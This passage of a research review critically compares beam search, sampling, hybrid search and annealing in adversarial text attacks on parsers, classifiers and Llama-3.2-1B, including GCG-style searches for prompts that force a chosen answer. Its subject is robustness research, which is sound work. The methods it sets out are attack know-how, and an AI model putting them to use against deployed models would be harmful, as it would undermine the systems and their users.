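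*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) provides some evidence from a related problem, finding short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a language model. One of the methods it tests changes one token at a time, choosing the best of a random batch of swaps that the gradient favours, much as SHARP's beam step chooses the best word for a random position. Across several runs from the same starting text, the median gap between the best and worst final activations was 0.20, where 1 is the strongest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text. So the method often ended with a weaker activation than it could have reached. Some of the gap may come from runs that were still improving when they stopped after 50 rounds, rather than from runs that were stuck.

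*LBA* attributes the problem to greedy searches that never revisit an edit. This explanation applies less to SHARP's beam search, which can change a word again, but only if the new version scores well enough to stay in the beam.

The acceptance rule lets sampling leave a local optimum, unless the word it needs to change is one that SHARP's sampler can't replace. But reaching a better sentence within 50 steps is much harder than leaving a local optimum. Suppose a 22-word sentence improves only if two particular words both change, and either change alone lowers the score. SHARP chooses replacement half the time and picks the word at random, so it has a 1 in 44 chance of trying to replace a given word at each step. If each word has five equally likely candidates, only one of which is right, and the sampler accepts the first edit three times in four despite the lower score, 50 sampling steps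 would make both edits about 3% of the time.

Hybrid search with r = 1 would succeed about 6% of the time. It has fewer chances to make the harmful first edit, but a beam step that picks the second word tries all five candidates and chooses the right one. Both estimates assume that no later step undoes the first edit, and the second also assumes that beam steps keep the lower-scoring sentence. A real sentence may have many such pairs of edits, which raises the chance of crossing at least one dip, but sampling does not reliably cross any particular one.

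Zhang, Jia and colleagues cite two sources for the idea of exploring before exploiting: a 2013 survey of evolutionary algorithms by Črepinšek and colleagues, and a 2021 review by Wilson and colleagues in a behavioural science journal. They conclude from these that a proper balance between exploration and exploitation can greatly improve results. This is close to true by definition, since a balance that didn't help wouldn't be called proper, and it doesn't specify what balance an attacker should use when editing sentences.

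To show how the search behaves, Zhang, Jia and colleagues plot the score over the 50 steps. It wavers early on, when sampling is frequent, then climbs steadily as beam steps take over. This is what the switching rule should produce, and it fits the idea that sampling explores and beam search improves. But it doesn't show that the early sampling helped the score climb higher. The score would probably also climb if beam search ran alone from the original sentence, and the paper has no curve for that case.

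Hybrid search fooled the parser slightly more often than beam search alone, as the argument predicts, but there are other possible explanations. SHARP's sampler tends to lengthen sentences, which may give the later beam steps more words to work with. The tuning may also have helped. Zhang, Jia and colleagues chose all their settings by the share of words the attack got the parser to analyse wrongly on 300 development sentences, then compared the three strategies on 300 sentences from the same development set. Hybrid search had an extra setting to tune, r, and a small r makes it almost identical to beam search, so a well-chosen r should match or slightly beat beam search even if exploration doesn't help.

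A better test would keep the same number of sampling and beam steps but shuffle their order. If exploring first matters, the shuffled version should do worse. Zhang, Jia and colleagues don't report such a test, or any results for different values of r.

### Simulated annealing

Hybrid search resembles simulated annealing, which also explores first and becomes greedy later, but annealing uses a single sampler throughout. The sampler always accepts a better proposal, and it accepts a worse one with probability

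e^(−d/T)

where d is how much worse the proposal is and T is a number called the temperature. The search lowers T as it goes. At a temperature of 0.1, the sampler accepts a loss of 0.05 with probability 0.61. At 0.01, the probability is 0.007, so the sampler now behaves almost like a greedy search that tries one random edit at a time.

SHARP's acceptance rule stays the same throughout the search, and only the frequency of sampling steps changes. In the nine-sentence example, SHARP would accept the move from 00 to 20, which lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.15, with probability 0.75 at any sampling step. With r = 1, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the last ten steps is a sampling step, which could lose some of the score that the beam steps had gained. A smaller r prevents this, because the search then takes only beam steps after step r·n.

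Annealing still scores only one proposal in a late step, while hybrid search compares up to ten sentences in a late step. Annealing therefore uses fewer queries per step, but hybrid search is less likely to miss a good word at the position it has drawn. Unlike hybrid search, annealing is guaranteed in theory to converge to the best sentence if it cools slowly enough, but the required schedule is far too slow for an attack.

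*Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses annealing to attack text classifiers. The search tries to lower the sum of the victim model's probability for the correct label, 0.01 for each changed word, and 0.1 times the loss of similarity to the original. A swap that lowers that probability by less than one percentage point therefore isn't worth making. Substitutes come from WordNet and HowNet. The temperature starts at 0.1 and never falls below 0.01, but it rises a little when a proposal is closer in meaning to the original than the current sentence is, so the search keeps exploring while it is finding faithful sentences.

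### ATGSL-FUSION

Li and colleagues found that annealing could still get trapped, depending on which words it changed first. To address this, they developed a second method, training BERT on about 40,000 successful examples from the annealing attack to fill in the changed words. The trained generator proposes several replacements together instead of choosing them one at a time.

ATGSL-FUSION combines the two. It proposes edits as the annealing attack does and keeps any that lower the sum. When a proposal fails to lower it, the program sometimes discards the current sentence and continues from a new one written by the generator. In the published algorithm, the chance of this jump is the annealing probability, e^(−d/T), so jumps become rarer as the temperature falls. Oddly, a proposal that raises the sum slightly triggers a jump more often than one that raises it a lot.

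The table gives success rates against BERT classifiers:

| Task | Annealing | Generator | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 94.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Long film reviews | 95.4% | 94.3% | 98.5% |
| News topics | 88.5% | 89.3% | 92.8% |
| Textual entailment | 95.7% | 96.8% | 98.6% |

Fusion had the highest success rate on every task, but it took more queries. On short film reviews it averaged 87 queries, compared with 72 for annealing and 43 for the generator, so it used about twice as many queries as the generator to raise the success rate by 1.5 points. These figures exclude the queries used to collect training data. If each of the 40,000 training examples took the 72 queries that annealing averaged on short reviews, collecting them took about 2.9 million queries to the victim model. An attacker would make up for those queries only by attacking a very large number of texts.

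The results support the idea that an occasional jump helps a stalled search. They are weaker evidence for using sampling to make the jump, because the generator had learned from thousands of earlier successes against the same kind of model. SHARP's sampler has no such training.

### TextHacker

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "hybrid" for a combination of local search and recombination. The attack uses only the victim model's label, not its probabilities. It works in the opposite direction from SHARP. Like LBA, it starts from random synonym swaps that change the label, then tries to undo as many of them as it can.

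The attack keeps a population of four adversarial examples. In each round, it does the following:

1. It mixes random pairs of examples word by word to make new ones (recombination).
2. It edits each example up to eight times. Each edit picks at most five changed words and puts back the original word or tries another synonym, and the attack keeps the result only if the victim model still answers wrongly (local search).
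3. It keeps the four examples with the fewest changed words.

Local search moves each example towards a local optimum, and recombination can move it out again by producing a text quite different from either parent. A table of weights guides both steps. After each edit, the attack raises or lowers the weights of the words involved according to whether the label stayed wrong, so it gradually learns which changes matter without access to any probabilities.

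With at most 2,000 queries per text, TextHacker fooled BERT on 81.5% of long film reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. The best rival that also saw only labels fooled it on 78.8% and changed 5.1%. Particle swarm, which also uses the probabilities, managed only 60.3% within this limit. Yu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of their attack:

| Version | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
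| Weights without the hybrid search | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| Hybrid search without the weights | 79.6% | 6.2% |
| Random mutation instead of local search | 79.1% | 6.1% |
| Genetic crossover instead of recombination | 81.3% | 3.7% |
| Full attack | 81.5% | 3.4% |

The weights add little to the success rate but nearly halve the number of edits. Replacing local search with random changes worsens the results about as much as removing the weights. Recombination is barely better than the crossover of an ordinary genetic algorithm. Crossover also mixes two texts, so the comparison doesn't show how the attack would do without mixing, which a test of the exploration argument would need to show.

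### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues propose ADAPT, which mixes beam search with gradient-guided edits to explain language models rather than fool them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B, for example, responds to text about the Marvel films. ADAPT looks for a text of about ten tokens that activates a given feature as strongly as possible, so that a person can work out from the text what the feature stands for.

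Hybrid search starts with beam search, which builds texts from single tokens by adding likely next tokens or inserting tokens in the middle. It runs three beams that don't compete with each other, so they are less likely to end up with minor variations of one text. Hybrid search then edits the results for 25 rounds. Each round randomly uses either token swaps chosen with the gradient, as in HotFlip, or swaps that are likely under the language model. Each of the three groups always keeps its two best texts and fills its remaining places with the edits that bring the largest improvements.

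Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It found a stronger activation than gradient-guided swaps alone on 70.4% of the features, and than plain beam search on 84.0%. Gradient-guided swaps did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, and the two methods often failed on different features. This is the best evidence among these methods that two searches can make up for each other's failures. It isn't direct evidence for SHARP's schedule, because ADAPT uses beam search first, to find good starting points, and then refines them with gradient-guided swaps.

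The experiments don't show which part of ADAPT is responsible for the gain, since Cardoso and colleagues don't report results with the beam-search start or the separate groups removed. They did find that gradient-guided swaps starting from text written by a language model beat those starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. They also tested whether a penalty for unnatural text would help the search avoid local optima, and found that larger penalties only lowered the activations.

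### Other ways to mix strategies

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) edits texts to make them harder for machines to translate. After each step, its search keeps the 50 best candidates and adds 15 random ones so that the beam doesn't fill up with near-copies of one text. Unlike SHARP's rule, this spreads exploration evenly over the whole search and never drops the best candidates to make room for it. The drawback is a larger beam, since the search has to expand the random candidates too.

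The "hybrid" attack in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) speeds up the choice of which word to edit and does not address local optima. The usual ranking removes each word in turn, which takes 215 queries for a 215-word review. The best version of the hybrid first removes whole sentences, picks the one whose removal matters most, and tests single words only within it. If that sentence is longer than a tenth of the text, the attack splits it further before testing words.

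On long film reviews, this lowered the average number of queries against a small version of BERT by 15%, from 425 to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%. Belde and colleagues report a larger reduction of up to 25.82%, but this seems to be relative to an older method that repeatedly halves the text, since their example is a drop from 484 queries to 362. Against Llama 3, the same approach took 436 to 459 queries, slightly more than the 430 that the word-by-word search took.

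## How the three strategies compare in tests

Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested beam search, Metropolis-Hastings sampling and hybrid search on the same tasks, using the same score and the same source of candidate words. They drew 300 random sentences from the development set of the Penn Treebank and attacked a dependency parser from 2017 and a part-of-speech tagger from 2016. Each search ran for 50 steps. The table gives the share of words the victim model got wrong, judged against reference model A, against reference model B, and against both on the words where they agree.

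| Task | Search | Against A | Against B | Where A and B agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Sampling | 18.7% | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| Parsing | Beam search | 33.6% | 35.4% | 31.7% |
| Parsing | Hybrid search | 36.6% | 38.7% | 32.8% |
| Tagging | Sampling | 5.8% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Tagging | Beam search | 14.8% | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| Tagging | Hybrid search | 15.1% | 16.3% | 13.1% |

Hybrid search had the highest rate in every comparison, and sampling had the lowest by far. Zhang, Jia and colleagues conclude that hybrid search benefits from both beam search and sampling, and they used it in all their later experiments. But on the words where the reference models agree, hybrid search beat beam search by only 1.1 points for parsing and 0.3 for tagging. The researchers suggest that tagging is the simpler task, so adding exploration to beam search helps little.

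The parsing gap is wider against a single reference parser, at 3.0 points against A and 3.3 against B, but this is probably weaker evidence than the 1.1-point gap. If A and B agree about equally often on both searches' sentences, the words on which they agree contribute at most 1.1 of the 3.0 points. The other 1.9 or more come from words on which A and B disagree. At least one of them is wrong about each of these words, so an answer counted as an error may be correct. SHARP's score also rewards words on which all three parsers differ, so a better optimiser will tend to produce more of them.

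### Unequal budgets

The three searches ran for the same number of steps but didn't do the same amount of work. A beam step scores up to 10 sentences and a sampling step only one, and hybrid search with r = 1 takes about equal numbers of each. The totals for each original sentence are roughly:

| Search | Sentences scored | Words wrong in parsing, where A and B agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 50 | 10.0% |
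| Hybrid search, r = 1 | 280 | 32.8% |
| Beam search | 500 | 31.7% |

Allowing for deletions, which need less scoring, lowers the totals to about 400 for beam search and 230 for hybrid search.

Sampling therefore had about a tenth of beam search's budget, and its low success rate doesn't show that it uses queries less efficiently. For the same computation as one beam search, an attacker could run the sampler about ten times on each sentence and keep the best result. Zhang, Jia and colleagues don't report such a test. They also don't say whether their sampler returned the best sentence it visited or the last one, which would understate its performance. The sampler may also do worse because it can't replace some words.

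Query budgets strongly affect how other attacks compare. *BufferSearch* (2023) compared a search designed for few queries with TextFooler and PWWS, two greedy attacks on classifiers. At small query limits, the search found several times as many adversarial examples as the greedy attacks, but the success rates converged as the limit rose. A test that gives one method a small budget and another a large one therefore partly measures the difference in budgets.

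Still, the sampler's 50 steps added surprisingly little over random edits, which made the parser get 7.9% of words wrong where the reference parsers agree, only 2.1 points less than sampling. The comparison is rough, since the number of random edits isn't reported. Sampling may also have improved other parts of the score, producing more fluent sentences than the random edits, whose average perplexity was 920, but there are no figures for the sampler's fluency.

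Hybrid search slightly outperformed beam search while scoring perhaps 56% as many sentences. If that estimate is right, the reduction in computation is more useful than the one-point gain in success rate. Hybrid search's lead would probably be larger if beam search were limited to the same number of sentences, because beam search would then have to stop after about 28 steps, when the success rate in SHARP's tests was still rising. But the reduction in computation is smaller when r is smaller, and the value of r is unknown.

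### How much of the difference could be chance

Penn Treebank sentences have about 24 words on average, so 300 of them contain roughly 7,200. If each word were an independent trial, a rate of 32% measured on 7,200 words would have a standard error of

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 7,200) ≈ 0.0055

or about 0.55 points. Keeping only words on which the reference parsers agree leaves fewer trials. If they agree on four words in five, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 0.9. Hybrid search's 1.1-point lead in parsing is therefore only a little more than one standard error. It amounts to about 63 words, or one extra mistake for every five sentences.

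Errors on different words aren't independent, however, because a parser that picks the wrong main verb will usually give several other words the wrong head too. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of words in a sentence and ρ is the correlation between errors on two words in the same sentence. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 3.3 times as large and the standard error 1.8 times as large. This puts the standard error of the difference at about 1.6 points, well above the 1.1-point lead. The wider gaps against a single reference parser are about two standard errors, so they may be real, but the disputed words are a problem for them too.

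A test that compared the three searches sentence by sentence could detect a smaller difference than a test on the totals. The searches presumably attacked the same 300 sentences, and a sentence that is hard to parse is hard for all of them, so comparing results on the same sentence would cancel some of this shared variation. This test needs the results for each sentence, and the paper gives only totals.

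Tagging has a lower error rate and a lower standard error, about 0.4 points for each search. The 0.3-point gap between hybrid and beam search is about 20 words, too small to be evidence of a real difference. Sampling trails by about 22 points in parsing and 10 in tagging, far too much to be due to chance.

These estimates cover only the choice of sentences, not the randomness of the searches themselves. Zhang, Jia and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but they give a second set of results for hybrid search on 300 development sentences, in the experiment where they removed parts of the score. The parser got 35.8% of words wrong against A, 39.0% against B and 32.8% where A and B agree, compared with 36.6%, 38.7% and 32.8% in the first set. It isn't clear whether the second set comes from a new run, a new sample or both. The two results against A differ by 0.8 points, which is not much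 less than the 1.1 points that separate hybrid search from beam search.

The same kind of discrepancy appears in a number that doesn't involve search. In one of the paper's tables, the original victim parser and parser A give different heads to 3.9% of the words in the unedited test sentences. In another table, where the two parsers have swapped roles, the share is 3.7%. Swapping roles can't change this share, so either the parsers or the counting must have changed slightly between the experiments.

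### Fluency and meaning

The side-by-side test measured only success. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report perplexity and BERTScore for hybrid search but not for beam search or sampling, so the test can't show which strategy produces the most fluent sentences or best preserves the meaning. One might expect beam search and hybrid search to be similar in these respects, because both use most of their computation to pick the highest-scoring sentences by the same formula, but there is little basis for guessing how sampling would compare.

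A fair comparison of perplexity would need more than 300 sentences, and the same ones for all three strategies. On one treebank, hybrid search's average perplexity was 157 on the test set but 188 on 300 sentences from the development set, a difference of 20%. A median would be preferable to an average, which depends heavily on a few very unusual sentences.

### Hybrid search against earlier attacks

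Zhang, Jia and colleagues then compared hybrid search with two earlier attacks on parsers, this time on the test set. These were Zheng and colleagues' word-replacement attack, which may change at most 15% of the words, and Han and colleagues' trained generator.

| Sentences | GPT-2 perplexity | BERTScore | Wrong against A | Wrong against B | Wrong where A and B agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 156 | 1 | 3.9% | 9.1% | 1.7% |
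| Word replacement | 282 | 0.94 | 7.5% | 14.5% | 2.8% |
| Trained generator | 174 | 0.80 | 14.5% | 19.9% | 5.6% |
| SHARP with hybrid search | 157 | 0.92 | 35.3% | 37.8% | 32.4% |

SHARP's hybrid search has nearly six times the generator's success rate when success is measured by whether the reference parsers agree. When volunteers judged 50 sentences per attack, its success rate was only 1.6 times the generator's. The automatic count probably favours SHARP, because the same reference parsers guide its search and grade the result.

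SHARP's sentence-level rate was 98.7% against parser A and 100% where the parsers agree. Any word that is wrong by the consensus is also wrong by parser A, so the consensus rate couldn't be higher if both rates covered the same sentences. It must leave some sentences out, probably those for which the reference parsers don't produce identical trees. Heavily attacked sentences may be less likely to be included, so the 100% could cover only a small part of the test set.

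SHARP's advantage over the earlier attacks more likely comes from its score and its larger search space, which includes insertions and deletions, than from the hybrid schedule. Beam search alone came within about a point of the hybrid on the development set and would presumably have beaten the earlier attacks by nearly as much, so these results are not evidence for the hybrid schedule in particular.

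When the original victim and parser A exchanged roles, hybrid search did about as well as before, but the generator did much better:

| Attack | Measure | Original victim | Roles exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | Words wrong where the references agree | 5.6% | 13.4% |
| Trained generator | GPT-2 perplexity | 174 | 245 |
| SHARP with hybrid search | Words wrong where the references agree | 32.4% | 30.8% |
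| SHARP with hybrid search | GPT-2 perplexity | 157 | 143 |

When the victim model changed, the generator's success more than doubled, but its text became less fluent, and SHARP's lead shrank from nearly six times to 2.3 times. The generator's sentence-level rate fell from 53.8% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with more words being wrong unless the set of sentences used to calculate that rate also changed. Hybrid search changed less on every measure. The experiment doesn't include beam search or sampling, so it's unknown whether their ranking would hold for a different victim model.

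In tagging, hybrid search made the victim get 10.7% of words wrong where the reference taggers agree, compared with 2.3% for the generator. With tagger A as the only reference, the generator's rate was slightly higher, at 13.8% compared with 12.8% for hybrid search.

### Tests on classifiers since 2022

No one appears to have repeated the three-way test since 2022, on parsers or any other kind of model. This is less certain for large language models, where a comparison may have been published recently under different names. Other studies compare one of the strategies with a method outside these three, or use beam search and sampling for a different purpose.

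In *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, by Ni and colleagues, adding the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule to the same proposals lowered average perplexity, where lower values suggest more fluent text, from 331 to 133 on news texts and from 213 to 142 on short film reviews. The score contains no fluency term, so the improvement is probably a side effect of making fewer edits. The share of changed words fell from 17.2% to 11.0% on the news texts.

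The second paper, *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024), compares samplers with a genetic attack and particle swarm. These are the average perplexities of the examples that fooled BERT-based classifiers:

| Dataset | MHA | Reversible jump, with modification reduction | Genetic attack | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 223 | 141 | 132 | 292 |
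| Emotions in short texts | 311 | 221 | 291 | 362 |
| Short film reviews | 210 | 169 | 192 | 197 |
| Long film reviews | 160 | 61 | 211 | 91 |

In MHA's own tests, its sentences had lower perplexity than those of a genetic attack, but here they have higher perplexity on three of the four datasets. Using the Metropolis-Hastings rule evidently doesn't guarantee fluent text, since on most of the datasets the perplexity gap between the two samplers is larger than the gap between MHA and the genetic attack. The attacks also succeeded on different texts, so small differences in perplexity are unreliable.

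Changing the candidate words affects a sampler's results even when the search stays the same. Against a small classifier of news texts, the reversible jump sampler with modification reduction had a success rate of 85.1% and a perplexity of 159 using HowNet's synonyms, 90.1% and 156 using RoBERTa's suggestions, and 93.8% and 127 using only words on both lists. Requiring words to be on both lists improved both fluency and success, apparently because the remaining candidates were better.

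Neither paper tested beam search, and Fazla and colleagues didn't test a sampler. Their beam search took about twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm when attacking a BERT classifier of Twitter rumours. Their comparison with OpenFact, the best system in the same shared evaluation, also shows that a higher success rate can come with a greater change in meaning. Against the adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier of propaganda, beam search fooled the model on 97% of texts and OpenFact on 93%, but the average similarity in meaning was 0.55 for beam search and 0.75 for OpenFact. OpenFact had the higher combined score on four of the five tasks with that model.

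### Beam search and sampling from a trained generator

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* compares beam search with sampling, but in a different role, as ways to generate paraphrases. A paraphrasing model produces 48 versions of a sentence, and the attack succeeds if at least one fools the classifier and meets the constraints. Both methods build each paraphrase word by word from left to right. Beam search looks for the paraphrases that are most probable under the model, while sampling draws each word at random from the model's likely next words. This sampling has no acceptance rule, so it isn't Metropolis-Hastings sampling. The attack doesn't query the classifier until all 48 paraphrases are finished.

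The study also tested two versions of beam search that divide the 48 places into groups and penalise a group for resembling the others. The table gives success rates before the model had learned to write adversarial examples and after, using the higher of two settings for randomness in training:

| Method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | Financial news, before | Financial news, after |
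|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 30.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Beam search, 6 groups | 20.6% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| Beam search, 48 groups | 24.5% | 37.3% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

Sampling was about twice as successful as beam search before the paraphrasing model was trained to fool the classifier, but beam search was ahead afterwards. This is probably because an ordinary paraphrasing model gives the highest probability to safe paraphrases, which a classifier handles well, so trying less likely ones helps. Training raises the probability of sentences that fool the classifier, so the most probable paraphrases become the ones an attacker wants. Beam search's success depends on how well the quantity it maximises matches the attacker's goal. SHARP's score directly measures the victim's disagreement with the reference models, which is closer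 to the situation after training, and beam search did well there too.

Sampling didn't produce more varied examples either. The study measured variety by counting clusters of similar paraphrases. After training, sampling gave the fewest clusters and beam search with six groups gave the most. Training seems to concentrate the model's probability on a few sentences, so a sampler draws the same ones repeatedly, while a beam always holds 48 different sentences. Median perplexity was about the same for all the methods except beam search with 48 groups, which produced the least fluent text.

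Results varied a lot between training runs. For each setting, the study trained the model three times and chose the run that did best on validation data. Beam search with 48 groups succeeded on 66.0% of film reviews at the lower randomness setting and 37.3% at the higher one. The paper's text gives beam search's best success rates as 61.9% and 82.0%, but its table gives 85.5% and 88.1%. The 82.0% would put beam search behind sampling on financial news, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs. This makes the size of beam search's lead doubtful, particularly on financial news.

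With beam search, the trained model reached an 85.5% success rate on film reviews using 48 queries per text, not counting the queries it used during training. Attacks that edit words one at a time ranged from 39.6% with 42 queries to 93.9% with 976. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024) also found that its generator, with a beam of 32, beat two word-editing attacks by wide margins at small query limits and stayed fairly competitive with them at limits of up to 4,096.

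### Sampling for readable prompts

The most recent evidence on sampling and fluency comes from *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026), which tests a task that resembles an attack. *BayesPrompt* starts from an answer, such as "Roger Federer", and looks for a question that would make Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, give that answer. Its score multiplies the model's probability of the answer given the question by the probability of the question itself. MHA's score has the same form, with the wrong label in place of the desired answer.

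One test compared a Metropolis-Hastings sampler with three gradient-based methods on 371 answers. GCG uses the gradient to choose token swaps without regard to fluency, and GCG-Reg adds a fluency term. GD-PEZ adjusts the word vectors and rounds them to real words as it goes.

A language model judged which method's question would most naturally lead to each answer. It chose the sampler's question for 329 of the 371 answers, GD-PEZ's for 23, GCG's for 13 and GCG-Reg's for 6. The sampler's questions were also the closest to human-written ones in fluency. GCG's questions were mostly gibberish, but they made the model more confident of the answer than human-written questions did. The sampler's questions made it slightly less confident than the human-written ones did.

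The judge's comparison was uneven, though. The sampler began from a question written by a second model, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues had trained to generate a question from an answer, while the three other methods began from random tokens. When those methods started from the same kind of written question, all three became more fluent, and GCG-Reg came close to the sampler on both fluency and confidence, but the judge didn't assess these versions. Most of the sampler's apparent advantage therefore probably comes from the starting question and the fluency term. Its remaining advantage over GCG-Reg is small, and beam search wasn't tested.

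The sampler accepted only about 2% of its proposals. Nando Tezoh and colleagues think this means it started in a good region and made small, precise changes, but it could also mean that the sampler hardly moved from its starting question. Some of the final questions still read badly, such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?". The judge didn't rate the starting questions by themselves, so it isn't clear how much the sampling improved them.
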